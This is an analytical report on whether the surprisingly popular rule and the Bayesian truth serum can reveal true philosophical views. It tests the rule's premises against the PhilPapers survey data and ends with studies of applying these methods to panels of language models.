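Many philosophical claims are different. Platonists hold that abstract objects such as numbers exist. If they are right, numbers presumably exist whatever the rest of the world is like, and the claim that they exist is a *necessary truth*, one that could not have been false. No possible world would then lack numbers, and it is hard to make sense of asking how many philosophers would believe in numbers in a world without them. On David Lewis's influential account of "if … would" sentences, any such sentence that starts from an impossible supposition is true. "If there were no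 numbers, 20% of philosophers would believe in them" would be true, and so would the same sentence with 80%, so the account does not give the single figure that the proof needs.

One reply is that a "world" in the proof can be any answer that respondents cannot yet rule out, and doesn't have to be a possible world in this sense. Prelec and colleagues identify each world with a possible answer to the question, and their proof uses only the probabilities that respondents attach to answers and signals. People can be unsure about a necessary truth, and can reason about what they would expect to see in either case.

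An example from arithmetic tests this reply. The number 91 is not prime, because it equals 7 × 13, and this could not have been otherwise. But many people would guess that it is prime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of people say "prime" when they see a real prime such as 97, and 70% say it when they see a number like 91 that only looks prime. Respondents who know these figures but are unsure about 91 will predict that between 70% and 95% of the group will say "prime". The actual share is 70%, so "not prime" is surprisingly popular, and the rule correctly selects it. The fact that an answer is necessarily true therefore does not by itself prevent the rule from working.

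However, the respondents based the 95% figure on their experience with other numbers whose status they know. A philosopher estimating how much support Platonism would have if it were false has very few settled questions to learn from. According to Chalmers, the claims that philosophers have come to agree on are mostly smaller and often negative, such as the claim that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. Agreement on those claims is a poor guide to what philosophers would think about numbers if numbers did not exist.

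We can also check whether philosophers have the knowledge that the model assumes. In the Philadelphia model, everyone knows how the vote would go in each world, so an organiser could settle the question by announcing that 67% had voted "yes", and all the yes voters would change their minds. Bourget and Chalmers published the vote on thirty philosophical questions, and philosophers did not all switch to the same side. Evidently they don't know precisely enough how much support each answer would get if it were true to infer the right answer from the vote. Their predictions might still lean in the right direction, and the rule can work with rough knowledge, but the organiser would then be relying on knowledge that none of the respondents could state.

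The necessity of philosophical truths also causes a difficulty about the respondents. Ideal Bayesian reasoners give every logical truth a probability of 100%, so they would all know that 91 isn't prime and wouldn't need a poll. The same goes for any philosophical question that pure reasoning can settle. For such questions, the proof can apply to human beings only by analogy. A philosopher's "signal" would have to be something like an argument she finds convincing, and her ignorance would have to come from reasoning she hasn't done yet. The analogy seems reasonable in arithmetic, where people who have tried dividing 91 by 7 know more than people who haven't.

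### 3. Respondents share a common prior

In the formal model, all differences of opinion come from private signals, so two respondents who told each other everything they knew would agree. Robert Aumann proved a stronger result in 1976, that if two people share a prior and their probabilities for a claim are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Philosophers publish their opinions, read one another for decades and still disagree, which suggests that they did not start with the same prior.

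Their training is one reason. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen asked why we keep believing what our upbringing taught us when we know that the upbringing is why we believe it. Boot explains in *Paradoxes of Conviction* that Cohen found this paradoxical because his argument implies that people are starkly irrational in cases where we don't normally think so. One of Cohen's examples was the distinction between analytic sentences, which are true because of what their words mean, and all others. Cohen had learned to accept this distinction at Oxford, and noticed that people of the same generation who had studied at Harvard, where W. V. Quine taught, mostly rejected it.

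For a two-answer question, though, the rule does not need a fully shared prior. Unless a respondent is already certain of a true view, she predicts too little support for it, however likely she thinks it is. Oxford and Harvard can therefore disagree by any amount about how likely a view is, as long as they agree on how much support it would get if it were true and if it were false.

Even that assumption may be too strong. Suppose 30% of a group are dualists, who think that the mind is not physical. The physicalists think that human brains produce dualist intuitions whether or not dualism is true, so they expect 30% of people to be dualists either way. The dualists think that they are directly aware of something non-physical, so they expect 30% of people to be dualists if dualism is true but only 5% if it is false. If they are 80% confident in dualism, they predict 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5%, or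 25%. The average prediction is then 28.5%, which is below the actual 30%, so dualism is surprisingly popular, and it would be equally so if the physicalists were right about everything.

An organiser could instead assume that everyone shares a prior and treat a philosopher's training as part of her signal. Philosophers who trained under the same teacher would then have much the same signal, so their opinions would not be independent.

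### 4. Opinions are independent once the truth is fixed

Philosophers influence one another through teaching, hiring and journals. Chalmers thinks the analytic–synthetic distinction was unpopular for decades partly because of Quine's power in the profession and his influence on graduate students. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online discussion of a later survey, gives a smaller-scale hypothetical example, an email thread among colleagues about Newcomb's problem. In this puzzle, you choose whether to take one box or two from someone who has predicted your choice. If few people in a field have heard of the puzzle, one such thread could shift the answers of everyone who has.

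People also choose their fields. Among philosophers who picked either theism or atheism, Bourget and Chalmers found that 21% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were atheists, compared with 87% of the others. The specialists may know arguments that others don't, or religious people may be more likely to take up the subject.

Some shared influences do no harm. If all respondents have read the same famous paper and know that the others have too, the paper is part of the common prior, and the rule allows for it. Influences that reach only part of the group cause the trouble.

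A model with invented numbers shows how much trouble arises when students adopt their founder's view. Suppose a view has an even chance of being true, and the founder of a school judges such views correctly 60% of the time. The founder's students make up 30% of all philosophers. If the founder accepts the view, all the students do, and if not, nobody does. Everyone knows these facts, but only the students know what the founder decided.

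If the founder accepts the view, the students correctly predict 30% support. The other philosophers think the founder is as likely to have accepted it as not, so they predict 15%. The average prediction is 19.5%, which is less than the actual support, so the view is surprisingly popular. If the founder rejects the view, its support is zero, which is less than the group predicted. The rule therefore always gives the founder's answer, and is right 60% of the time, however many philosophers the organiser asks. If a thousand philosophers had each judged the view independently with 60% accuracy, even a simple majority vote would almost always have been right.

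Everyone in this model is honest and rational and has the same prior, and the view gets more support on average if it is true than if it is false. The poll fails to improve on one person's opinion only because 30% of the group have copied that opinion.

### 5. A view gets more support if it is true

*Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* sets out, and then questions, a pessimistic argument that philosophers' opinions are no guide to the truth. According to this argument, philosophers disagree too much to be very reliable, nobody can tell which of them are, and so no philosophical judgement is justified.

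More agreement among philosophers might not be a better sign of truth. In *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, Helton (2022) imagines a large and long-lived community in which nearly all philosophers agree on the central questions and argue only about details. Helton finds it obvious that something is wrong with this community, which seems closer to a group with a shared doctrine, though not all philosophers share this intuition. Helton concludes that either such agreement goes with some philosophical defect or our present methods are too crude to produce philosophical knowledge. Neither conclusion gives us a reason to treat support for an answer as a sign that it is true.

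The rule can work even if philosophers do not converge and most of them are wrong. For example, a view might get 25% support if it is true and 20% if it is false. Three quarters of philosophers would then reject it even if it is true, but its level of support would still be evidence of whether it is true. So the pessimist has to show that truth makes no difference to what philosophers believe, which is a much stronger claim than that they are often wrong. Chalmers points out that philosophical arguments can move an undecided listener even though committed opponents can always reject a premise. If good arguments are at least slightly easier to find for true views than for false ones, true views should gain some support over time.

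A slight advantage is hard to detect, however. Suppose a view would get 30% support if true and 28% if false, and respondents predict about 29%. With 1,000 independent respondents, chance typically moves the result by about 1.4 percentage points, so the rule would pick the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. If a common bias made a view more attractive when false than when true, the rule would tend to pick the wrong answer, and asking more people would make that error more likely.

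### 6. Predictions go wrong only because the truth is uncertain

In the Philadelphia model, respondents mispredict the vote only because they are unsure which world they are in. Real people also misjudge what others think, and sometimes a whole group makes the same mistake.

Psychologists call one such mistake *pluralistic ignorance*. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *What If Most Americans Are Pro-Diversity After All?* (2025) gives the example of a lecturer who asks whether there are any questions. Nobody raises a hand, so each confused student concludes that the others have understood. In *On the rationality of pluralistic ignorance*, Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen describe it as a systematic discrepancy between private beliefs and public behaviour. They argue that it can arise even among perfectly rational people, so we can't rule it out by assuming that respondents are rational.

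Misjudging other people's opinions can make an answer much more popular than predicted. In a 2019 poll reported by Nautilus, 74% of Democrats said they would be comfortable with a female president, but only 33% thought their neighbours would be. Some of those neighbours were presumably not Democrats, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, most of us would take a 41-point difference as a sign that people had misjudged their neighbours, not as evidence about whether a woman should be president.

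Philosophers could make the same mistake about an unfashionable view. Suppose 40% of them privately find it plausible that all matter is conscious to some degree, but most of these keep quiet to protect their reputations. Everyone else judges by the journals and predicts that 15% do. In an anonymous survey, the view would then be surprisingly popular. Its defenders could reply that people who hold a view despite the risk to their careers probably have reasons for it. The risk does rule out ambition as an explanation, but not a religious upbringing or a liking for strange ideas.

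Because the rule uses only the average prediction, misjudgements in different directions tend to cancel out, but a shared misjudgement does not. If a view would have had a surprise gap of −5 points, and everyone underestimates its support by a further 10 points, its gap becomes +5 and the rule's answer changes. Showing respondents the results of an earlier poll on the same question wouldn't solve this, since they would then predict roughly the right share and there would be no surprise left to use. Results from other questions might be more useful, because respondents could learn from them what their colleagues are like without being shown the answer.

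### A closed school

Several of these premises can fail together. A school of philosophers might admit students who already lean towards its central view, teach them from its own journals and hire its own graduates. None of this depends on whether the view is true, so if the school makes up 30% of the profession, 30% would hold the view either way. Outsiders rarely meet members of the school, so they predict that 10% of philosophers hold the view. Members mostly meet each other, so they predict 40%. The average prediction is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40%, or 19%, which is below the actual 30%, so the view is surprisingly popular whether or not it is true.

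The result looks much like the "no" vote in the Philadelphia model:

| | "No" on Philadelphia | The closed school's view |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 33% | 30% |
| Share that its supporters predict | 29% | 40% |
| Share that everyone else predicts | 14% | 10% |
| Average prediction | 19% | 19% |
| Surprise gap | +14 points | +11 points |

The information scores don't expose the school either. Its members would score +0.68 and the outsiders −0.13.

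The members' own prediction does offer a clue. In the two-world model, nobody overestimates the support for a true answer or underestimates the support for a false one, so all the predictions should fall on the same side of the actual share. Here, the members predict too much support and the outsiders too little. An organiser can check for this without knowing the truth, but the check is unreliable. A closed school whose members happened to predict 29% would pass it, as would the founder's students in the earlier model, while real experts who overestimate how many people share their knowledge would fail it.

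To do better, the organiser needs more than a single poll of answers and predictions. She could start with specialists. Geography teachers should answer "no" to the Philadelphia question more often than other people, wherever they trained. If philosophers who have studied the school's question closely but trained elsewhere also tend to accept its view, something other than membership is persuading them. Because people choose their specialities, asking the same philosophers before and after they study the question would be better still.

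She could also ask people for their reasons. Those who know that Philadelphia isn't the capital can name Harrisburg, and they may have learned it from a map, a teacher or a visit. The members of a closed school are more likely to repeat one argument they all learned from the same book. If so, their votes together should count for little more than one vote. This evidence is easier to fake, since philosophers are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. Chalmers describes how they sometimes reject a conclusion first, then work backwards to find a premise they can deny.

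Changes of mind may be the most useful evidence. If yes voters and no voters explain their answers to each other, many yes voters will switch when they hear about Harrisburg, but few no voters will switch, because they already knew that Philadelphia is large and famous. The organiser could similarly give philosophers who have no firm opinion the best arguments on both sides and see which way they move. Chalmers observes that arguments move people more when they start out undecided. A school that owes its size to selection and hiring should win over few undecided philosophers. Movement towards a view wouldn't prove it, since a persuasive argument can be wrong, but it would show that the view can attract people who were not chosen for it.

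### What the truth serum needs

The Bayesian truth serum requires much less, because its purpose is to get sincere answers. The "worlds" in its proof can be possible distributions of opinion. There is a fact about how many philosophers believe in moral facts, even if there are no moral facts. That number could have been different even if the answer to the philosophical question could not, so necessary truths cause no difficulty. The method also doesn't require true views to attract more support than false ones.

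Independence is also easier to defend. If 30% of philosophers hold a view, a randomly drawn colleague has a 30% chance of holding it, whatever the respondent believes. If a founder persuaded everyone who holds the view, the 30% already includes that influence.

The founder's school shows how the two methods differ. Suppose the founder has accepted the view, and everyone else answers and predicts honestly. A student who says she holds the view gets an information score of +0.49, and if she denies it she gets −0.14, so she does best to be honest. An outsider who falsely claimed to hold the view would risk an unlimited loss, because the founder may have rejected it, in which case nobody holds it. These calculations don't use the founder's 60% accuracy, so the scores would be the same if the founder were always wrong or if the question had no right answer.

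Someone who thinks that moral judgements express attitudes and are neither true nor false can still use the truth serum to find out which attitudes philosophers sincerely hold. She can also use the surprise gaps, as long as she reads them as evidence about philosophers and not about morality. A large gap would be evidence that a view is more common than the profession realises, which is worth knowing if pluralistic ignorance has kept its supporters quiet. She would then be discovering the same misjudgement that makes the surprisingly popular rule unreliable.

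The Bayesian truth serum still requires respondents to share a prior about their colleagues' views. Otherwise a philosopher, like the vegetarian at the conference, may expect a lower score for reporting her real view.

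## What philosophers answered and what they predicted

In November 2009, philosophers supplied both the answers and the predictions that the surprisingly popular rule needs. Bourget and Chalmers, who edit the online research index PhilPapers, asked them for their views on thirty questions in the PhilPapers Survey. In a companion Metasurvey, they asked people to predict the results. Bourget and Chalmers wanted to know how well philosophers understand their own profession, and made no claim about which views are true.

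The target group was the regular faculty of 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries and mostly in the analytic tradition. Bourget and Chalmers report in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that 931 of its 1,974 members (47%) took the Survey. Each question offered two to four positions, and respondents could "accept" or "lean toward" one of them. They could also say, among other things, that they accepted both, found the question unclear or didn't know the issue well enough. In the main results, Bourget and Chalmers combine "accept" with "lean toward" and group all the remaining answers as "other".

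*The Philosophical Metasurvey* (2009), the form for the predictions, told people that they should already have taken the Survey. It then asked them to predict what percentage of the target group would choose each position and what percentage would fall under "other". PhilPapers counts 438 of the 727 people who made predictions as professional philosophers or holders of a PhD. The published table averages the predictions of the 216 people who belonged to the target group.

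Their predictions were poor. The average error was about 15 percentage points, the same as predicting an even split on a question where philosophers divided 65 to 35.

### Hanson's four indicators

The economist Robin Hanson soon suggested using the results to estimate which philosophical views are true. In *Majoritarian Philosophy*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson listed four indicators:

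- the most popular view among everyone who took the Survey
- the most popular view among the faculty of the 99 departments
- the most surprisingly popular view among the same faculty, which Hanson called a Bayesian truth serum indicator
- the most popular view among faculty who specialise in the subject.

Hanson then compared the second indicator with his own opinions and found he could comfortably accept the leading view on 25 of the 30 questions. He was strongly tempted to disagree on only two, one of which was whether there are moral facts. Hanson leaned towards "no", but all four indicators pointed to "yes", so he thought he should seriously consider changing his mind.

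The other question was whether aesthetic value is objective. Hanson favoured "subjective" and wrote that specialists did too, while the faculty as a whole picked "objective", which was also surprisingly popular. Bourget and Chalmers later published figures in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* that contradict Hanson about the specialists. Among specialists in aesthetics who took a side, only 26% chose "subjective", compared with 46% of other philosophers.

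Hanson mentioned surprising popularity for only these two questions. He didn't work out the third indicator for the other 28 or ask how often it disagreed with the second. He hoped someone else would analyse the data.

Bryan Caplan, whose post on Econlib (2009) had drawn Hanson's attention to the Survey, was reluctant to treat a consensus of philosophers as a benchmark of truth. He had once asked philosophers what they were experts at. They mentioned describing other philosophers' views and checking arguments for validity, but nobody claimed that the profession was good at finding true answers. The Metasurvey casts some doubt on the first of these skills, at least for describing the views of the profession as a whole.

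### The largest surprise gaps

The surprise gaps and counts in the rest of this section are this report's own calculations from a table in *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, which gives the average predicted share and the actual share for most positions. Bourget and Chalmers removed the "other" answers from both and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. The surprise gap is their published error with the sign reversed, and it may differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rounded shares. Where the table omits a position, its share is 100% minus the total for the listed positions.

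These ten views beat their predictions by the most:

| View | Predicted share | Actual share | Surprise gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic value is objective | 32.3% | 54.3% | +22.0 |
| There is a real distinction between analytic and other sentences | 50.0% | 70.6% | +20.6 |
| Scientific realism: successful theories describe a real world, including the parts we cannot observe | 67.0% | 86.6% | +19.6 |
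| One should divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five | 70.5% | 89.9% | +19.5 |
| Moral judgements express beliefs, which can be true or false | 60.1% | 79.5% | +19.4 |
| Laws of nature are more than regularities in what happens | 52.1% | 69.8% | +17.8 |
| We can know some things without relying on experience | 62.3% | 79.5% | +17.2 |
| Whether it is true to say that someone "knows" something depends on the context | 39.0% | 54.1% | +15.0 |
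| Truth is correspondence to the facts | 47.3% | 61.6% | +14.3 |
| There are moral facts | 52.9% | 67.0% | +14.1 |

The largest negative gaps are −22.0 for the view that aesthetic value is subjective, −20.6 for rejecting the analytic–synthetic distinction and −19.6 for scientific anti-realism.

On questions with three or four positions, the views that fell furthest short of their predicted support were mostly unpopular ones. Predictors expected 17.6% of philosophers to favour relativism about knowledge claims (3.9% did), 18.1% to favour the theory that truth depends on what can be known (8.3% did), and 13.6% to be sceptics about the external world (5.3% were). People who have to divide 100% among several positions may be reluctant to give any of them almost nothing. If so, they will underestimate the leading position whatever its merits.

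### Six disagreements with the majority

The surprisingly popular view was also the most popular one on 23 of the 30 questions, taking the largest gap where there were more than two positions. On one question, about whether moral judgements necessarily motivate people, the predicted and actual shares were both 54.0%, so neither side was surprisingly popular. That leaves six questions on which the rule picks a less popular view:

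| Surprisingly popular view | Predicted share | Actual share | Surprise gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalism: reason is a source of knowledge in its own right | 33.5% | 44.3% | +10.8 |
| The mind is not physical | 27.6% | 32.4% | +4.8 |
| Non-naturalism about philosophy | 33.0% | 34.2% | +1.1 |
| A name means more than the thing it names | 44.4% | 45.4% | +1.1 |
| A person whom a teletransporter rebuilds from new matter has died | 45.5% | 46.3% | +0.8 |
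| Take one box in Newcomb's problem | 40.0% | 40.4% | +0.4 |

The last four gaps are too small to distinguish from chance. Only about 490 respondents chose a side on Newcomb's problem, for example, so chance alone would typically move the result by about two points. That leaves rationalism and non-physicalism as the only serious disagreements with the majority.

The rule agreed with the majority so often because predictors usually underestimated the majority. On the 21 questions with two positions, the more popular one got 67% on average, and predictors expected it to get 59%. The two-world proof would lead us to expect this if the majority were usually right. But we would also see it if predictors didn't know which side was ahead, since the rule favours the majority view, whether or not it is true, when predictions are close to 50%.

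Hanson found that moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, was both popular and surprisingly popular. The second finding added little to the first, because predictors had predicted 53% support, roughly what they would have said if they had no idea how popular it was.

Rationalism is a more promising case for the rule because its supporters look like an expert minority. Most philosophers who took a side chose empiricism, the rival view that knowledge comes from experience, and predictors expected an even larger majority. Among those who took a side, 56% of specialists in the theory of knowledge chose rationalism, compared with 42% of other philosophers.

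Specialists can be used in this way to check the rule on other questions too. Bourget and Chalmers list the positions on which specialists and other philosophers differed most, and for eleven questions the list shows whether specialists were more or less likely than others to hold the surprisingly popular view. They were more likely to hold it on six:

- aesthetic value
- abstract objects
- political philosophy
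- normative ethics
- the sources of knowledge
- the nature of truth.

They were less likely to hold it on the other five:

- God
- knowledge claims
- laws of nature
- what justifies a belief
- Newcomb's problem.

A score of six out of eleven is about what we would expect if surprising popularity had nothing to do with what specialists think. Specialists can be wrong, and the rule's one-box answer to Newcomb's problem rests on a gap of only 0.4 points. But if the rule picked out the views of better-informed philosophers, it would probably have scored higher.

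### What happens to the "other" answers

Removing "other" answers also affects the gaps. Bourget and Chalmers removed them because predictors greatly underestimated how common they would be, and they thought the error might reflect mistakes about how people fill in surveys more than mistakes about people's philosophical views. This makes sense for comparing the main positions, but on some questions it changes which position is surprisingly popular.

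On the question of moral realism, 56.4% of respondents to the Survey chose realism, 27.7% chose anti-realism and 15.9% gave some other answer. Without the "other" answers, realism's share is 56.4 ÷ (56.4 + 27.7), or 67%. The average prediction of realism's share, after the same adjustment, was 52.9%, so realism has a gap of +14.1 percentage points.

To put the "other" answers back, we also need to know what share people predicted for them, which the published table omits. Suppose they predicted 10%. The remaining 90% would then be divided in the same proportions as before, giving realism a predicted share of 0.9 × 52.9%, or 47.6%. Realism's gap would be 56.4 − 47.6, or +8.8. The same steps for rationalism and empiricism give a very different result:

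| | Gap without "other" | Predicted share with "other" | Actual share with "other" | Gap with "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | +14.1 | 47.6% | 56.4% | +8.8 |
| Moral anti-realism | −14.1 | 42.4% | 27.7% | −14.7 |
| Other | | 10.0% | 15.9% | +5.9 |
| Rationalism | +10.8 | 30.2% | 27.8% | −2.4 |
| Empiricism | −10.8 | 59.9% | 35.0% | −24.9 |
| Other | | 10.0% | 37.2% | +27.2 |

Moral realism stays surprisingly popular whatever share we assume people predicted for "other", although "other" exceeds its prediction by more if that share was less than about 8%. Rationalism is the rule's most striking disagreement with the majority, but it is surprisingly popular only if people predicted at least 17% for "other". If they predicted 10%, both rationalism and empiricism are less popular than predicted, and "other" is the surprisingly popular answer.

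On some questions, an "other" answer mostly reflects a lack of knowledge. When asked about two theories of time, 58% of respondents gave an "other" answer, and more than half of these said they weren't familiar enough with the issue. On rationalism and empiricism, though, most "other" answers were opinions about the question. The most common were that an intermediate view is right (11.4% of all respondents), that the question is too unclear to answer (9.8%) and that both positions are right (6.3%). Specialists rejected the choice between the two positions 39% of the time. If there is an expert minority on this question, some of its members may be among the people the published table leaves out.

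The best solution would be to remove only the people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue, and count "both are right" and "the question is unclear" as answers. But the Metasurvey asked for one prediction for all "other" answers combined, so nobody can calculate a separate gap for each.

### Why the data fall short of the method

Even if there were no "other" answers, the data would not fit the method, which compares a group's votes with the same group's predictions. Here the votes come from 931 people and the average predictions from 216. The 216 were told to take the Survey first, so most of them presumably voted too, but we don't know what at least 715 of the voters would have predicted.

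The predictors were also volunteers with no reward for accuracy. Bourget and Chalmers considered offering a prize for the best predictions, but decided against it because it might encourage people to guess when they had no idea. Younger philosophers tended to make better predictions, so a group with a different mix of ages might have produced different gaps between predictions and answers.

Published averages also combine the predictions of a view's supporters and opponents. In the two-world model, supporters expect the view to be more popular than opponents do. We can't check this for any single question without separate averages for the two sides. We also can't calculate information scores or look for the warning sign of a closed school.

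Two published results bear on the first point, but neither settles it. People underestimated the popularity of their own views by 2.5 points on average and overestimated that of opposing views by 1.4 points. Philosophers may still have the tendency on which both methods depend, because most people hold popular views and nearly everyone may have underestimated those. A philosopher who accepts the analytic–synthetic distinction and predicts 60% support for it has underestimated her own view by 11 points, but she may still expect more support for it than its opponents do.

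The other, more encouraging result is that people who predicted accurately across the whole Metasurvey were more likely to accept knowledge without experience, the analytic–synthetic distinction and the belief theory of moral judgement. All three views were much more popular than predicted. We would expect this result if supporters of those views predicted higher shares for them and so came closer to the actual figures. However, the correlations are weak, at 0.24 or less, and they concern accuracy on all thirty questions together.

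Nine of the questions have more than two positions, and for these a positive gap doesn't guarantee the right answer even among ideal respondents. In normative ethics, both deontology, which bases morality on duties, and virtue ethics, which bases it on character, got more support than predicted, by 3.9 and 2.7 points. The prediction-normalised vote could be used to choose between them, but it requires the average prediction made by each position's supporters.

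A researcher with the individual answers could solve several of these problems. Bourget and Chalmers told participants on the Metasurvey form that they might share the data, without names, with a limited number of other researchers. Better calculations would still not show that a gap is evidence of truth, because that depends on premises about philosophers that surveys of this kind don't test.

### Did the surprisingly popular views gain support?

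Bourget and Chalmers asked the same thirty questions in 2020, along with seventy new ones, but did not repeat the Metasurvey. PhilPapers (2020) explained in advance that predictions would be less interesting now that the results of the first Survey were well known. We therefore have no surprise gaps for 2020, but we can check whether the views that were surprisingly popular in 2009 became more popular afterwards.

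For this comparison, *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) uses 648 respondents from 100 departments similar to those in the first Survey. It measures each view's *swing*, the change in its lead over the average support for the views on that question. For example, moral realism rose from 56.4% to 59.9% while anti-realism fell from 27.7% to 25.8%. Realism's lead over the average of the two rose from 14.35 points to 17.05, a swing of +2.7.

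The comparison covers 28 questions. It excludes one that had no surprisingly popular view in 2009, and political philosophy, which the published table leaves out. Of the 28 surprisingly popular views, 15 gained support and 13 lost it, with an average swing of only +0.2 points. The size of the gap made no obvious difference, as four of the ten views with the largest gaps in 2009 gained support and six lost it. The objectivity of aesthetic value, which had the largest gap, lost 3.4 points and was no longer the more popular view.

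Excluding "other" answers from the shares in both years gives a slightly better result, with 16 views gaining support, 11 losing it and one practically unchanged. Among philosophers who took part in both surveys, 11 views gained support, 16 lost it and one stayed level.

This comparison is slightly biased against the surprisingly popular views. If a view did well in 2009 partly by luck, that luck both widened its surprise gap and made a later fall more likely. The changes are so small that this bias could hide a slight upward trend.

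Even a clear upward trend would have been weak evidence of truth, because a view can gain support when people learn that it is surprisingly popular. Bourget and Chalmers suggest that received wisdom in philosophy depends on what philosophers think most of their colleagues believe. They imagine a philosopher who accepts the analytic–synthetic distinction but leaves it out of an article because she wrongly thinks most of her colleagues reject it. After reading the Survey, she can use the distinction openly, and her students may pick it up from her. The distinction could gain support this way even if Quine was right to reject it.

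Support can also grow without anyone changing their mind. The swing toward belief in knowledge without experience was +4.3 points across the comparable departments, but −1.5 among the philosophers who answered both times. Some of the gain must have come from differences between who answered in 2009 and who answered in 2020. Departments may have hired believers, or believers may have been more willing to fill in the second survey, which only 27% of the comparable group completed.

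## Applying the scores to language models

Language models are convenient respondents because an organiser can ask one the same question hundreds of times, and get as many vote predictions as she likes, for very little money. But the surprisingly popular rule has done poorly with models as voters. Peer prediction has done better as a way to evaluate and train them, mainly by catching dishonest answers.

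### Polling five models

In *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026), Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues polled five open models, which anyone can download and run. The models ranged from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Every question had two possible answers. One hundred questions were about facts, 100 asked whether an everyday scenario made sense, 100 were about events after the models' training data ended, and 35 were expert-level questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

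Each model answered every question 25 times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary, which gave 125 votes per question. In separate prompts, the models predicted what percentage of language models would answer "yes".

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried five ways of combining the votes, including majority voting, weighting by confidence and the surprisingly popular rule. None was reliably more accurate than a single answer from a single model. Every method predicted future events about as well as a coin toss. On the factual questions, they also applied the methods to each model's answers separately, and the surprisingly popular rule's accuracy was within about two percentage points of majority voting's for all five models.

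The results on everyday scenarios are hard to interpret. One model's single answers were right 62.5% of the time, but the majority of its answers was right on only 39% of the questions. That is possible only if many of the wrong majorities were narrow. Narrow majorities should often change when a model answers again, yet only 1.5% of them changed when the researchers varied the amount of randomness. The researchers' treatment of unclear answers may have distorted these figures.

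### Why more votes don't help

Asking a model the same question again adds little new evidence, since it mostly shows what the model tends to say. Asking different models is of limited help because they often make the same mistakes. On a set of mathematics problems, when several models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Earlier research that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable.

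Shared knowledge and shared misconceptions could explain some of this agreement. To test for other causes, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used questions with no right answer. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told the models to answer each with A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance would predict, with a correlation of up to 0.35. The measure accounts for how often each model chooses each letter overall, so these models must have responded to particular strings in similar ways.

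Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that models share built-in biases as well as knowledge. In this test, though, the shared bias may be only a habit of picking a letter the model has just seen. If the characters came evenly from the 94 on a standard keyboard, about three quarters of the strings contained a capital A, B, C or D, so models with this habit would often agree. The habit would not explain why models make the same mistake in mathematics.

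Whatever its cause, correlation limits how much adding voters improves a panel's reliability. If every pair of voters has a correlation of 0.35, the average of *n* votes is only as reliable as the average of *n* ÷ (1 + 0.35(*n* − 1)) independent votes. Five such voters are about as reliable as two independent ones, and a panel of any size is less reliable than three.

A separate problem was that the models were better at predicting each other's votes than at finding the truth. Their vote predictions tracked the votes closely, while their confidence tracked accuracy only weakly. The surprisingly popular rule relies on respondents mispredicting the vote because they are unsure of the truth. A language model that has learned how models usually answer such questions can predict the vote without knowing which answer is right, which leaves no gap between the predicted and actual votes for the rule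 to use.

### The inverted rule on Humanity's Last Exam

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues make seemingly conflicting claims about how surprising popularity performed on Humanity's Last Exam. On the 35 questions from that benchmark, they inverted the rule to pick the answer that was less popular than predicted, and the inverted rule was right 80% of the time. In the main text, they take this to show that the surprise signal pointed systematically away from the truth, but in an appendix they write that the original rule "yields large gains" on the same benchmark.

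Both descriptions can be accurate. The researchers report that the models answered 5.7% of these questions correctly, or two out of 35. If this figure and the 80% both describe the pooled votes, the inverted rule was right on 28 questions and the original rule on the other seven. Seven is much better than two, but far worse than the 17 or 18 expected from coin tosses.

Almost any rule would have scored well on these questions if inverted. Always choosing the opposite of the majority answer would have got 33 of the 35 right, or 94%. The 80% therefore reflects the questions more than the rule.

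The models did so badly largely because of how the makers of Humanity's Last Exam chose their questions. They rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, and later models with similar training tend to repeat the earlier models' mistakes. The majority answer is therefore often wrong on this benchmark. The surprisingly popular rule can correct a wrong majority only if some voters have good evidence for the right answer, and the selection removed many of the questions on which models had such evidence.

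### Slightly less accurate, but better calibrated

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested several rules based on the truth serum, using 871 items of code that four language models had reviewed. Every rule was about one percentage point less accurate than majority voting. The differences were statistically significant, and a test on 150 general questions showed the same pattern.

The significance tests also suggest that the rules changed very few of the panel's decisions, and only for the worse. Liu compared the methods item by item and reports p-values of 0.031, 0.0078 and 0.0039. An exact test gives these values if the majority was right and the rule wrong on 6, 8 and 9 items respectively, and the reverse never happened.

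However, the same rules reduced calibration error by 21% to 32%. Calibration error is the difference between how confident a method is and how often it is right. If a method is 90% confident in a group of answers and 70% of them are right, its error for that group is 20 points. Liu explains that the truth serum shrinks extreme results, which makes it somewhat less accurate but also less overconfident. Liu therefore recommends choosing a panel's answer by majority vote and using the truth serum to estimate how far to trust it.

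Liu blames the loss of accuracy partly on the models' shared training data, which breaks conditional independence, and partly on the models not being strategic agents. The first explanation is more convincing, because having no motive to lie makes the truth serum's incentives unnecessary but doesn't make its scores less accurate.

### A theorem in favour of majority voting

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove a theorem that seems to explain why the surprisingly popular rule fails with language models. They calculate how often each pair of models agrees across many questions, and use these rates instead of asking the models for predictions. If two models agree on 70% of two-answer questions, a model that answers A counts as predicting a 70% chance that the other will answer A too. They also randomize which answer to each question is labeled A.

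The theorem compares an answer's *advantage* under two rules. Under majority voting, the advantage is the number of votes for the answer minus the number it would get if the votes were spread evenly. Under the surprisingly popular rule, it is the number of votes for the answer minus the predicted number. Ai and colleagues prove that if the models do at least as well as guessing and their answers are independent once the truth is fixed, the right answer's expected advantage is at least as large under majority voting as under the surprisingly popular rule.

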